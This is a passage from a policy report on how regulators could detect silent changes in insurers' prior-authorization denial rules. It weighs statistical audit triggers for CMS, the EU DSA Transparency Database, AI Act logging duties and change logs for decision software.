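The Senate staff proposed that CMS set fixed thresholds for yearly rises in an insurer's denial rate. A rise above the threshold would trigger a focused audit, in which doctors would review more of that insurer's denials. A fixed threshold is easy to understand and leaves CMS less room to ignore an inconvenient result. But the staff did not specify a threshold, or say whether to measure the rise in percentage points or relative to the old rate.

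That choice would change which cases CMS examined. The table applies two possible triggers to the Senate's figures for the three insurers.

| Trigger | Rises between 2019 and 2022 that would lead to an audit |
|---|---|
| At least 10 percentage points in a year | UnitedHealthcare: rehabilitation and long-term acute care in 2021 and 2022. Humana: long-term acute care in 2022 |
| At least 50% above the previous year's rate | UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

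In 2022, the 10-point trigger would have flagged UnitedHealthcare's long-term acute care, where denials rose by about 670, but not its skilled nursing care, where denials rose by about 15,900. The relative trigger would have missed a 16-point rise in the insurer's denial rate for rehabilitation.

Small plans create another problem. Suppose a plan receives 200 requests each year and its rule denies 20% of them. The standard error of the change between two years is:

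√(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

A 5-point trigger would flag this plan by chance in about 11% of years. With 100 such plans, CMS would start about 11 unnecessary audits a year. But a plan with 20,000 requests could raise its denial rate by 4 points, adding 800 denials, without triggering an audit, even though that rise would be ten standard errors, far too large to be chance.

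A better trigger would allow for the uncertainty in each plan's figures. For example, CMS could order an audit only if:

rise in denial rate − 2.33 × standard error > 2 percentage points

If the true rise is 2 points or less, this trigger flags a plan by chance no more than about 1% of the time. For plans with a denial rate of about 20%, the rise needed for an audit would depend on size:

| Requests per year | Standard error | Rise needed |
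|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 points | 11.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

However, small plans could change a lot without being audited. If the plan with 200 requests began to deny 30% of them, the change would trigger an audit only a little over a third of the time. CMS could detect more of these changes by pooling plans that belong to the same company or use the same contractor, and by combining several years of data.

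The comparison should also use rates within service categories, adjusted for case mix, so that a change like Humana's between 2019 and 2022 does not trigger an audit. It needs a fixed baseline too, because otherwise the largest plan in the table could raise its rate by 2.5 points every year and never trigger an alarm.

Any published trigger also gives insurers a reason to relabel denials. CMS should therefore watch partial approvals, withdrawals and payment refusals alongside denials, and audit some insurers at random even when their figures look normal.

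### The EU's database of content-moderation decisions

The European Union already publishes individual decisions in another field, content moderation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to explain each decision to restrict a user's content, such as removing a post or showing it to fewer people. The platforms send these explanations to the European Commission, which has published them in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023.

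Each record includes the type of restriction, the reason, the kind of content and the relevant dates. It also shows whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. The database does not include the post itself.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed about 353 million records from eight large social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms' volume of restrictions, stated reasons, speed and use of automation. They also checked the records against the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, with the most at X (formerly Twitter). Such checks are possible only because outsiders can download the individual records.

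Researchers can also use dated records to find the day a platform began removing more posts for a given reason. But they usually cannot tell whether its decision rule changed, because the database, like New York's records of police stops, omits cases in which nobody acted. Removals for hate speech could jump because the rule became stricter, because hateful posts surged after a news event, or because moderators started using a different label. Without the posts, nobody can re-review the decisions or adjust properly for case mix.

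The American draft, by contrast, includes approvals as well as denials, along with diagnoses and appeals, but as it stands, only the regulator would see the records. Complete records held by a regulator are probably more useful for detecting a policy shift than public records of refusals alone, provided the regulator analyses them.

### Recording changes to the system

A dated record of changes would make outcome statistics much easier to interpret, because an analyst could test for a change at a known date instead of searching the whole series.

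The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include some that public authorities use to decide on benefits, to have them assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

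When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those that decide on benefits.

These duties would miss many silent policy shifts. If a provider described an adjustable threshold in its original assessment, moving the threshold within the planned range might not count as a substantial modification. New instructions to staff do not change the software. Six months of logs are also not enough to compare one year with the next. Canada's guidance has a similar gap for minor retraining.

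CMS has so far declined to impose such requirements. When commenters on the 2024 rule asked it to make insurers report the software and people involved in each decision, it replied that the value did not outweigh the extra effort. It also put off a request to record AI use in the service-level collection, saying it would consider further fields in future updates. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

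A log with the date of every change to the model, its thresholds, the services under review, the contractor, the instructions to reviewers and their performance targets would be more useful than a yes-or-no field for AI, which would not reveal a new version of the same software. The log would have included naviHealth's decision in November 2023 to lift its restrictions on skilled nursing requests, as well as any change to EviCore's "dial". A company could send the log to the regulator in confidence to protect trade secrets. The regulator could then compare the dates with the outcome data and ask for details only when a logged change coincides with a shift in outcomes.
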